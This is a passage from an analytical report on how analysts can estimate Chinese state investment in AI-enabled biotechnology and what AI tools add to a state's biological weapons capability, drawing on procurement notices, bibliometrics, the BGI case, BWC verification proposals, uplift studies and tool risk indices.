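The highest result in the last row is 120 times the lowest. The three shares are unlikely to all be at their extremes together, but they may not be independent. For example, a fund in a province with a strong drug industry could find it easier both to raise money and to spend it on biotechnology.

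The result in this example depends most on the AI-enabled share, which in turn depends largely on how "AI-enabled" is defined. Counting every laboratory that uses a language model could include nearly all of biotechnology, while counting only projects to train new biological design tools might give a few per cent. It makes sense to settle the definition before searching for better financial data, and to publish it with the result.

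An error of five percentage points in the amount raised changes the fund's total by 500 million yuan, which is more than the entire AI-enabled portion. An analyst can't detect a small project by subtracting known spending from a total this uncertain.

### What the PLA's published contracts cover

Military spending is harder to trace because part of it is secret. But the PLA publishes some of its requests and contract awards, and researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used them in two studies.

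McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They used a broad list of Chinese keywords to find candidates, then sorted these by the words in their titles. Separately, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to classify each notice against a written definition. They accepted the result when the two methods agreed, and a person read the notice and decided when they didn't.

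Companies and institutes with long-standing military ties won the most contracts individually, but 243 of the 338 organisations with at least two awards were newcomers (nontraditional vendors). They won 764 contracts worth $100.8 million, counting only those with published values, while state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts. The academy does research in many fields, but the prominent winners that McFaul and colleagues name specialise in automation, robotics and optics, so its total is weak evidence about its biologists.

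About three-quarters of the notices gave a value. These contracts totaled $535.5 million over the two years and averaged about $256,000 each. At seven yuan to the dollar, the 36 million yuan a year in the fund example would pay for about twenty contracts of that size. McFaul and colleagues cite estimates that put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. Their procurement data leave out classified contracts, and they warn that the sample may not represent AI purchases as a whole.

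The researchers are missing a set of contracts from early 2023, so they compare only May to December of each year. They report that the number of notices rose by 16%, but the counts they give, 1,039 and 1,249, amount to a rise of about 20%. The error does not affect their argument, but anyone who reuses the percentage should recalculate it.

None of this shows how much the PLA spent on AI for biology or medicine, because McFaul and colleagues excluded medical projects. The title words that counted against a notice include the Chinese for "medicine", "clinical", "disease", "blood" and "bioinformatics". Their search list has no terms for proteins, genomes or vaccines. It includes "genetic algorithm", but that is an optimisation method inspired by evolution and need not involve biology. A notice about protein design could still have matched a general term such as "deep learning", so the dataset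 may include some biological work. To measure that work, researchers would have to drop the medical exclusions, add biological keywords and have someone with scientific training read the matches.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

The second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers an earlier stage of buying, when the PLA invites proposals. It started with more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in the same two years. A language model translated them and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset, checking the Chinese text, and chose requests concerned with command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

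Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for systems to detect ships and submarines, create or identify deepfakes, and help commanders make decisions. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most of the budgets were small and many of the deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was often paying for prototypes. The researchers could not tell whether the requests led to working products.

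This study does not give a share for biology or medicine either. It covers command and intelligence, and the researchers chose not to count requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks at once. Outsiders would also struggle to check individual examples. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to specific documents because they are sensitive, though the researchers invite readers to contact them about sources.

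Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly the PLA described sensitive projects, including some for offensive cyber operations and warfare in orbit. This openness does not show that a biological weapons project would also appear in public tenders. China can legally seek many cyber and space capabilities, and the PLA has reason to advertise these projects because it wants bids from commercial firms. Biological weapons are banned outright, so a public tender for one would amount to admitting a violation. Finding no weapons work in a search of tenders should therefore barely change an analyst's view.

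### The House committees' report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the joint report whose foreword describes state support for AI developers. The inquiry was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex.

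The evidence includes PLA purchasing. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency story about the report, the committees cited an October 2024 notice seeking models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a notice of 10 July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and asked for it to support "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

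The medical request of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to run on local equipment and help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. A civilian hospital might want the same things, and keeping patients' records on local machines is an ordinary precaution. DeepSeek and Qwen are general-purpose language models, and nothing in IANS's description involves designing proteins or studying pathogens. The notice is good evidence that the PLA wants AI in its health service, but it provides almost none about weapons work.

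The first CSET study, by McFaul and colleagues, would have excluded a contract for this system as medical, so an analyst who relied on its data alone might wrongly conclude that the PLA had little interest in AI for medicine.

Because anyone can download these models, a military institute with its own programmers may not need to issue a tender. The PLA issued the notices in the House report because it wanted a supplier to do some of the work.

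### From spending to purpose

Funding is reasonable evidence of priority, especially when it continues for several years after the announcement. It also gives a rough idea of scale. It is often most useful for showing how the work is organised, because contracts and share registers list the bodies that work together. A fall in visible spending is harder to interpret, because the project may have ended or moved into the classified budget.

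An award notice may not show the purpose of a purchase. If a military medical institute bought a protein-design model, the notice could name the institute, the supplier and the price, and still be worded the same whether the institute wanted an antidote or a toxin.

Military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to obtain civilian work, but showing that it has obtained a particular piece of work requires evidence such as a contract, a shared laboratory or a transfer of staff. NSCEB goes too far when it tries to close this gap by reasoning that, under the policy, any advance in Chinese biotechnology directly strengthens the military, since that would include even a better food preservative.

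The same reasoning would apply to the United States. NSCEB notes that the 2026 defence act contains a provision for the American military to prepare biological data for use in AI. An analyst in Beijing could cite that provision and present total federal spending on biotechnology as military investment. Most American readers would rightly object that the money pays largely for medicine and that preparing data is not making a weapon. The objection applies equally to similar Chinese spending.

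## Measuring research output

Scientists usually have to publish to get jobs and grants, so some state-funded research eventually appears in journals. A paper lists its authors and their employers, often names a funder, and describes the work, which a contract notice may not do. Analysts who count papers in bulk, a method called bibliometrics, can see where a country's scientists are concentrating and whom they work with. The method is much less useful for finding a secret programme, because its staff would probably have orders not to publish.

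### From a definition to a count

An analyst first defines the field. "AI-enabled biotechnology" could cover every hospital study that uses software to read scans, or only papers that introduce a new biological design tool, and the first count could be many times larger than the second. The analyst then searches for papers that fit the definition. A keyword search is easy for others to repeat but misses papers that use different words. A classifier, a program that learns from papers people have already labelled, can find more of them, but its mistakes are harder to explain.

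People have to read some of the results to check how well a search worked. Suppose a search picks 10,000 papers out of 100,000. Reviewers read a random 200 of the chosen papers and find that 170 are relevant, so about 8,500 of the 10,000 probably are. They then read a random 500 of the 90,000 rejected papers and find five relevant ones, which suggests the search missed about 900. In this invented example, the search found roughly 90% of the relevant papers. The estimate of missed papers is shaky because it is based on only five papers, each of which counts for 180.

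Next, the analyst uses the authors' addresses to assign papers to countries and institutions, but institution names can be confusing. According to RAND's profile *Beijing Institute of Genomics*, the institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is also called the China National Center for Bioinformation. The Shenzhen company BGI was formerly called the Beijing Genomics Institute. A program could merge the state institute with the company if it matches names loosely, or count the institute as two organizations if it matches them strictly.

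After assigning the papers, the analyst can count them, see how often other researchers cite them and calculate how fast the total is growing. Funding acknowledgements identify who paid for the work, and author addresses identify military co-authors. Citations take years to build up, so they measure older work best. Growth rates are misleadingly high for anything that started small, since a rise from 10 papers to 40 is growth of 300%.

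### What the papers are about

*Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research*, an April 2025 report from Georgetown's CSET by Steph Batalis, Catherine Aiken and James Dunham, examines how biologists use AI. The team worked with experts at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, to choose ten subfields. They identified publications using classifiers that score papers for their relevance to AI and to each field, and used keywords and medical subject headings to fill gaps. They then extracted the tasks and methods mentioned in titles and abstracts.

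The team found more than 29,000 papers published since 2010. The most common tasks were classification, diagnosis and segmentation (dividing an image into its parts). The most common method was the convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, which rarely appeared in the papers before 2015. The papers belonged to thousands of research clusters, so the team favoured clusters with a lot of AI, relevant concepts and high predicted growth, and cut the list to about 100 by manual review. Many of these still dealt with tasks such as counting blood cells or finding polyps in endoscope images.

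A country could therefore publish a great deal on "AI and biology" by getting better at reading medical images. The ten subfields include cancer, neuroscience, rare diseases and protein structure prediction, but not virology, bacteriology or toxicology. That choice suits a study of how biologists use AI in general, but it means papers on pathogens are counted only if they also fall under one of the ten subfields. An analyst worried about weapons would have to add the missing subfields and repeat the work.

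The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, based *Hot research topics in AI and biology* on its Map of Science, which sorts the world's publications into clusters of articles that often cite each other. Analysts searched for clusters relevant to both AI and biology that had gained at least 500 articles in five years and contained a higher share of recent work than 75% of all clusters. Of the more than 35,000 clusters related to AI or biology, 15 met these criteria. They included work on predicting protein structures, interpreting genomic data, diagnosing cancer from biopsies, spotting crop diseases and finding drug targets.

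Batalis's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* examined who published and funded the research in those 15 clusters. The United States and China published the most papers, in nearly equal numbers, with India close behind. China's National Natural Science Foundation was the largest funder in the world, and three other Chinese agencies were in the top ten. Only about a third of the papers (9,109 of an implied total of roughly 27,000) had any funder data. If the database captures some countries' grants more completely than others', the missing data could change the ranking of funders.

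The results also depend on the thresholds. ETO's analysts point out that users could try other values, and a small line of research would never reach 500 new articles, however dangerous it was. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that grouping papers by citations alone sometimes put very different subjects together, so the map now also compares their text. The study of the 15 clusters describes the older method, so the same search today might produce a different list.

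ETO's *Hot topics in AI and bioinformatics* gives one of the few measured figures for how much of a biological field uses AI. It reports that nearly 11.9% of bioinformatics articles from 2025 relate to AI, up from 5.9% in 2010. Bioinformatics is the computational end of biology, so the share in biotechnology as a whole may well be lower. Because the figure is a share of papers, an analyst could not simply apply it to a budget.

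### How counting rules change the leader

Many papers have authors in several countries. Whole counting gives each country credit for a full paper, while fractional counting divides the credit among them. Suppose country A publishes 50 papers alone and 50 with one foreign partner each, while country B publishes 90 alone. A leads 100 to 90 under whole counting, but B leads 90 to 75 if partners split the credit equally. Because the counting rule can reverse a ranking, a ranking that omits its rule is of little use.

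Published comparisons of China and the United States differ for similar reasons. *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts China ahead on highly cited biotechnology papers and reports that its biopharmaceutical patents rose by more than 300% in a decade. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* says the United States has more biotechnology patents and companies than any other country. Both claims about patents can be true, because China's total could grow that quickly and still be smaller than the US total.

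The data company Clarivate and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank countries by their activity in "research fronts", which they identify mainly through co-citation, that is, by finding earlier papers that later ones cite together. According to Research Information's *Clarivate and Chinese Academy of Sciences release Research Fronts Report*, their 2025 comparison placed the United States first and mainland China second across 11 broad areas of science and social science, with the gap narrowing. The result is more credible because a Chinese state body had no obvious motive to favour the United States, but the ranking covers far more than biology. Clarivate's *2025 Research Fronts Report* does list the AI-driven prediction and design of biomolecular complexes as an emerging front.

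The US biotechnology commission avoided papers and patents altogether in its December 2025 comparison. NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), a staff paper, collects figures on the later stages of drug development, mostly from news reports, banks and other secondary sources:

| Measure | Earlier or American figure | Later or Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' share of large drug-licensing deals | 5% in 2022 | 42% in the first quarter of 2025 |
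| Clinical trials on the World Health Organization's registry platform, 2024 | About 6,000 in the United States | More than 7,100 in China |
| Innovative drugs approved by China's regulator | 20 in 2019 | 66 in 2023 |

The licensing figures cover deals with about $50 million or more paid upfront. The commission's staff describe the change as a rise from "near irrelevance to dominance", but 42% is less than half and comes from a single quarter, when a few deals could shift the share. The trial count gives a small early study the same weight as a large late one. A series of approvals that began before 2015 would mix two definitions of an innovative drug, because China changed its definition that year from a drug new to China to one new to the world.

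The staff paper is still good evidence that Chinese companies now develop medicines that foreign firms want to buy, but it doesn't separate AI-enabled work from the rest.

### Patents, models and datasets

Patents show what an organisation thinks is worth protecting, and they list joint owners. An analyst should group filings that cover the same invention, since a company that files in several countries may appear to have made several inventions. Text and citations can also help with grouping, and CSET's *Biotech* describes clusters that CSET has built by using both to link related patents. Patent counts can also rise because officials reward filing. A weapons laboratory would have good reason to avoid patents, since they normally require the owner to describe the invention in public.

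For AI-enabled biology, an analyst can also count the models and datasets that institutions release, noting the developer, the date, the training data and the terms of use. The analyst should count each original model only once, because it may appear in several sizes and in dozens of copies adapted by other people. Download figures include automated traffic and don't show how anyone used the model.

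Public releases are also becoming a less complete record of the best work. CSET says leading AI companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models, such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, over concerns about misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A fall in open releases could therefore mean that developers are being careful. Counting releases also doesn't show whether a released model is dangerous.

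### BGI's papers with military institutes

Military co-authorship is the bibliometric measure most likely to alarm a reader. The best-known case is BGI, a very large genomics company that sells gene sequencing and medical tests around the world. Reuters published two investigations of BGI's military links in 2021.

Needham (2021) reviewed more than 40 public documents and papers for *China gene firm providing worldwide COVID tests worked with Chinese military*. Some concerned altitude sickness, which weakens soldiers on China's high borders. In a January 2020 paper, military researchers and the founders of BGI, the gene firm, reported experiments on the brains of monkeys with the illness. The PLA had funded the work as one of its "key projects of military science and technology". A 2017 study examined how a rapid climb affected healthy young men. BGI and military medical bodies also jointly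 held a dozen patents for tests that screen for genomes linked to disease, including a low-cost kit for detecting respiratory pathogens.

Computing was another link. Four BGI researchers also had posts at the National University of Defence Technology, which runs the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The head of the university's supercomputer programme, a major general, had published seven papers that BGI researchers co-wrote or supported with data and code.

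The second investigation, published in Taipei Times (2021), covered BGI's prenatal test, NIFTY. More than 8 million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests. Since 2010 the company had published at least a dozen studies with the PLA that tried out or improved the tests or analysed their data. In April 2011 an obstetrician at the PLA General Hospital began a joint trial with BGI, testing NIFTY on 3,000 women. A BGI study used a military supercomputer to re-analyse test data, map how common certain viruses were among Chinese women and look for links between genes and traits in Tibetans and Uyghurs.

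BGI told Reuters that its collaboration with military researchers was for academic purposes only, that its projects with the defence university had ended and that it used Tianhe-2 on a commercial basis. After the July story, it denied developing the tests in partnership with the military or giving test data to Chinese authorities, according to *China's gene giant says prenatal test not developed in partnership with military* (2021), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported BGI as saying it only supplied testing technology in the joint research.

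Part of this dispute is about the word "developed". The published trial shows that a military hospital helped to test NIFTY on patients, which only some people would call development. The dispute about data is harder to settle from papers. A joint study shows that military doctors worked with results from women at their own clinics, but not that BGI passed on the records of women in Poland or Thailand. Reuters found no evidence that the company had broken its privacy agreements or the rules. Needham wrote that the documents "neither contradict nor support" the American suspicion that China was using tests to gather foreign genetic data.

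Joint authorship shows that named people worked together on a subject around the time the paper was published. If the paper credits a military grant, it also shows that the armed forces wanted the work enough to pay for some of it. This is fairly strong evidence against a company's claim to have no military ties, but weak evidence of weapons work, because armies have obvious reasons to study altitude sickness, hearing loss and respiratory infections. Elsa Kania, a PLA specialist, told Reuters that BGI's pattern of collaboration was a reasonable concern for officials to raise, but that bioweapons based on the PLA's genetic research were not technically feasible at the time.

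An author's listed employer needs checking. Needham found three papers that linked BGI's chief infectious disease scientist, Chen Weijun, to the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Science, but BGI said he had not been affiliated with it since 2012. An analyst would need the date of each paper, and preferably of the research behind it, to know whether the two accounts conflict.

Raw totals can also mislead if they aren't compared with those of similar institutes. RAND found that researchers at the Beijing Institute of Genomics, the state institute with the similar name, wrote 112 papers with Chinese defence bodies between 2021 and 2025. Of its 828 authors, 39% had at least one such paper. These figures are low for an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, placing it in the 6th percentile. It had six papers with defence funding and no military-technology patents. RAND classed it as a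 "limited defence partner", meaning its contribution to defence was narrow or had ended.

RAND scores each institute from 0 to 4 on six indicators, which makes its judgement easier to challenge than a general impression. But its published rules don't cover the genomics institute, which scored 3 for research collaboration and 1 or 2 on everything else. A limited partner needs at least two scores of 3 or higher, and a civilian institute can have none above 2. RAND's choice of category is sensible, but an outsider couldn't reproduce it from the rules alone.

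### When papers stop appearing

A lack of published papers can be a sign of secret research. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back research on nuclear fission for fear that it would help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for reactions to his own discovery about fission. He found almost nothing on the subject, even from scientists who had recently published a lot about it. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Flerov was right about the secrecy, though Soviet spies had already obtained reports on British bomb research.

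Flerov had advantages that an analyst of AI and biology would rarely have. Fission was a small and exciting field, he knew who the leading authors were, and many of them went quiet at about the same time. A drop in one laboratory's output today has many possible innocent causes:

- a grant ended, or the lead scientist moved or retired
- the institute changed its name or merged with another
- the database lost a journal, or has not finished adding the latest year
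- a company held results back to protect a product or patent
- researchers switched to Chinese-language journals that the search does not cover
- a new law restricted the sharing of data
- the problem was solved, or the method didn't work

Legal changes can also reduce foreign co-authorship, as they did at BGI. Rasmus Nielsen, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that he ended a decade of work with the company soon after they published a large study in 2018. Changes in Chinese law had restricted foreign researchers' access to Chinese genomic data. On a chart, his departure would appear as a fall in BGI's foreign co-authorship at a time when its military links were attracting attention, and a suspicious analyst could easily attribute the fall to those links.

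When an institute publishes fewer papers, an analyst can look for the reason by tracking its individual researchers. If most of a team has moved to other employers and is publishing there, the moves probably explain the fall. If the whole team still works at the institute and has stopped publishing on one subject but not on others, secrecy is a more serious possibility, though a commercial contract could produce the same pattern.

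### What an automated screen would find

Nobody can read all the biology papers that might matter. An AI model could read them and flag the worrying ones, but most of its flags can be wrong if such papers are rare. Suppose 20 of 200,000 papers deserve concern, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 18 of the 20 along with about 2,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At half an hour per paper, one person would need about six months of full-time work to read all the flagged papers.

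The false alarms arise because the papers the analyst is looking for are rare. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless paper in 11,000. The table compares the original screen with two practical improvements. In the second row, another screen with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged. In the third, the analyst examines only 5,000 papers from selected institutes, which include 10 of the 20 papers the analyst is looking for.

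| Approach | Papers of concern found | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, all papers | 18 of 20 | About 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Two screens, all papers | About 16 of 20 | About 20 | About 45% |
| One screen, selected institutes | 9 of 20 | About 50 | About 15% |

The second row looks best, but it depends on the two screens making unrelated errors. Two language models trained on similar text will probably misclassify the same papers, such as vaccine studies with alarming titles, so the second check would have to use different information, such as a biologist's reading or the institute's purchasing records. The third row leaves a manageable number of papers to review, but it misses more than half of the papers of concern and assumes that the analyst chose the right institutes.

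It is also hard to verify that a screen catches 90% of the papers that deserve concern. After the first screen, about 198,000 papers remain unflagged, including two such papers. Reading a random 1,000 of the unflagged papers would give only about a 1% chance of finding either. Developers therefore have to test the screen on known examples, but there are few public examples of papers from secret weapons programmes. The calculation also assumes nobody is trying to fool the screen. Even a correct flag means only that a paper deserves a closer look, since most research that merits concern will have a peaceful explanation.

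### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, and he promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no explanatory document came with it, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article by a veteran observer of BWC meetings on the disarmament blog The Trench.

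There is a reasonable case for using AI to help monitor compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The relevant public material includes papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices in many languages. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that AI could compare this material with countries' yearly declarations and flag omissions or sudden changes, including an abrupt fall in a facility's publications. Analysts could do this without entering a laboratory. Before the speech, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had already recommended using AI to look for signs of illicit work, and it was planning its own pilot.

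The political case may be stronger than the technical one. The United States had rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001 and had since been reluctant to discuss verification. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argued that diplomats should use the speech to win American support for the BWC more generally. Russia, which often obstructs BWC talks, had called the proposal "brilliant".

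Supporters concede that using AI for verification has many limits. Fluegel accepted that the technical objections were well founded and that no expert expected AI to fill the gap in verification by itself. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) called the proposal a significant milestone but argued that enforcement would need purpose-built systems, with methods that others could audit and human supervision throughout. NTI wanted AI to be one part of a wider effort that included better declarations and a stronger secretariat.

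These conditions are more pressing because, if false alarms fell evenly across the papers, the countries that publish the most would face the most questions, whatever their conduct. A country that had published 50,000 of the papers would receive about 500 of the 2,000 false alarms, and one that had published 100 would receive one. Georgetown Security Studies Review raises the same problem and adds that 74 of the 113 countries that submitted declarations in the year it describes had restricted access to them. A system that used only public data would miss about two-thirds of the declarations and examine the more open countries most closely. The article therefore proposes that a flag should lead to an explanation and a chance to reply in writing, with a formal consultation only if doubts remain.

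A narrower system would avoid much of this. It would compare 113 declarations against public records, so even a fairly inaccurate program would flag few enough for officials to check by hand. It would find mistakes and omissions more often than weapons work, but members could correct those without accusing anyone. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, considers AI for this kind of reporting, for monitoring laboratory activity, and for classifying goods under export controls.

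Progress since the speech has been slow. By early December 2025 Fluegel had seen no further American action. On 15 December DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, was the main speaker at a lunchtime event held by the US delegation in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag problematic research, screen orders for synthetic DNA and detect outbreaks early. He added that AI might eventually support verification, but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI, according to The Trench. He later assured the Senate that an AI verification system was coming "in the very near term", but this is hard to assess because the United States submitted no working paper.

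The treaty's members were struggling with more basic matters. Their working group on strengthening the BWC failed to finish its report in December 2025 and had to schedule three more weeks of talks for 2026. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, which ended after a day. In August 2026, the working group made progress on creating a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on technology transfers, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group then had five days of negotiation left before it had to send its recommendations to the 2027 review conference. A December 2025 draft had proposed a new working group on compliance and verification, which Georgetown Security Studies Review saw as a possible way to introduce a one-year voluntary trial of AI.

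## Judging what AI tools add to a state's weapons capability

Plans, contracts and papers can show that a state has AI tools for biology, but not how much those tools would help it make a weapon. To judge that, an analyst has to compare what the state could do with AI to what it could do without it. A state can already do a lot without AI because it has trained biologists, laboratories and money. The United States and the Soviet Union both built biological weapons decades before useful biological design tools existed.

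Researchers call the improvement that AI brings "uplift". In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect that states may gain less than other users in relative terms, because states are already highly capable. They add that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

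Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raises an untrained group's chance of success from 1% to 4%, and a state laboratory's from 60% to 70%. The group's chance has quadrupled and the laboratory's has grown by only a sixth, but the laboratory has gained ten percentage points and the group three. Anyone monitoring states should care more about the laboratory's gain.

### Why most tests are about novices

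AI helps a novice mainly by supplying knowledge that other people already have. An expert is more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, or to use AI to work in a neighbouring field. The most worrying possibility for a state programme is that AI would let its experts do something that no expert could do before. Chan and colleagues describe four studies that measured uplift, and none of them tested that possibility:

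| Study | What people did | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using GPT-4 | 100 participants answered questions about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain in accuracy, not statistically significant |
| RAND | Teams planned attacks on paper | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| Laboratory trial, using models from mid-2025 | 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks | No significant gain in completing them, modest gains in partial progress |
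| Computer-based study, 2026 | Novices worked through eight sets of tasks | 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet |

The last two results suggest that AI helps novices more with computer work than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because the studies used different tasks. The studies also used different models, and a non-significant result in a group of 153 does not rule out a small effect.

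Written tests have the same limits. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own areas of expertise. The lead is impressive, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong, and the test didn't require anyone to make an experiment work. Many such tests are also too easy for newer models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks are no longer very informative for evaluators, although a set of harder ones still separates the models.

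The focus on novices comes partly from AI companies' safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This gave the companies a practical reason to test novices. Testing experts is also legally difficult, because a realistic study of weapons work could break secrecy laws or the BWC, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI.

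Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly enables novices. A study could test the first possibility by giving experienced teams a long, harmless project, letting half of them use AI, and comparing the time taken, failed attempts and staff required. Without such results, claims about states rest on inference. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, write that AI could enable states and other groups to develop more sophisticated weapons, but their paper is a research agenda that mostly sets out work still to be done.

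### The stages of a programme

A state needs much more than a design to have a weapon. The table divides a programme into six broad stages and rates the public evidence that AI would help with each.

| Stage | How AI might help | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and connecting published research | Strong, but a state can already hire experts |
| Design | Predicting and generating biological parts | Strong for proteins, early for whole genomes |
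| Laboratory work | Planning experiments, finding mistakes, running robots | Mixed |
| Production | Making a process larger and more reliable | Very little |
| Delivery | Modelling and planning | Very little |
| Organisation | Coordinating people, sites and records | Very little |

None of the four uplift studies measured production or the management of a large programme. The two that asked people to plan or answer questions may have touched on later stages, but only on paper. This lack of evidence should not be very reassuring, because the law most restricts research on the stages closest to a finished weapon. But it does mean that an analyst who claims AI has "transformed" a state's programme is relying on evidence from the first half of the table.

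At the design stage, it helps to ask exactly what a model achieved. Chan and colleagues distinguish a series of achievements, from predicting a protein's structure to designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and constructing a viable organism. Producing an organism with dangerous properties is a further step. Researchers have used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. A later study found that the viable genomes stayed close to known sequences. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study had taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to experimental confirmation.

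Steph Guerra of RAND made a similar judgement in August 2026, telling Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Both statements concern public knowledge, and a secret programme could be ahead of it.

### The protein-design results of November 2026

The clearest recent evidence on design comes from general-purpose models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models could use reasoning and code to design protein structures and sequences, work for which scientists had usually relied on specialised biological design tools. The laboratory tests covered small proteins that attach to a chosen target and redesigned parts of antibodies, both of which drug developers want.

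*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports laboratory results for proteins designed with GPT-6.2. In the first experiment, the model designed shapes for small proteins intended to bind to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) showed binding, with at least one success for each target. In the second, the model wrote new sequences for existing structures. Binding was found in 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), or about 70%, and in 179 of 272 antibody fragments, or about 66%.

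In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and to choose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, one of the best-known specialised tools, had reported a higher success rate of 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so differences between the targets may explain part of the gap.

The gap matters little to a well-funded laboratory. At a 19% success rate, a team has to test about five designs to find one that binds, and at 10.9% about nine. A state institute that can test hundreds of designs could work with either, and it could have been using the specialised tool for years. The OpenAI result therefore adds little to what a state with good protein designers can make. It may do more to increase the number of people who can do the work, since a scientist can describe the task in ordinary language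 and leave the coding to the model.

The results may also soon be out of date. In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, an older tool. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The internal model's advantage has not yet been tested in the laboratory. Even a protein that binds its target perfectly is several stages away from a weapon, because binding is only one property and the experiments did not cover production or delivery.

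### How researchers rate the tools

Analysts who want a broader view than one company's results can use ratings of many tools at once. The best known is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team built it. They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and the design of small molecules, and searched for tools in each. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced for detailed study. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.)

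RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* recorded when and where 57 tools appeared and which steps toward harm they could serve. It then gave each tool a single score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. Thirteen tools were rated "Red", meaning they were of high concern, and 15 were rated "Amber", meaning they called for case-by-case follow-up. The rest, just over half, needed no immediate action.

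Two widely quoted percentages come from these 13 tools. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing tools (13 of 57) had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those (which works out to 8 of 13) were fully open source. The team chose the 57 tools for being advanced, so the 23% does not apply to biological AI as a whole. The 61.5% is based on so few tools that reclassifying one tool's licence would change it by almost eight percentage points.

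The scoring method also affects the second percentage, because availability counts toward a tool's misuse score, which makes open tools more likely to end up in the Red group. Chan and colleagues report that the study found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how accessible it was.

A score that combines a tool's capability with its availability is useful for judging risk from the public at large, but less suitable for judging a state. A state could order a domestic company to hand over a restricted tool, or pay its own scientists to build one. If limited availability lowers the score of a very capable tool, the score will understate what the tool could do for a government. Analysts of state programmes would do better to look at capability separately.

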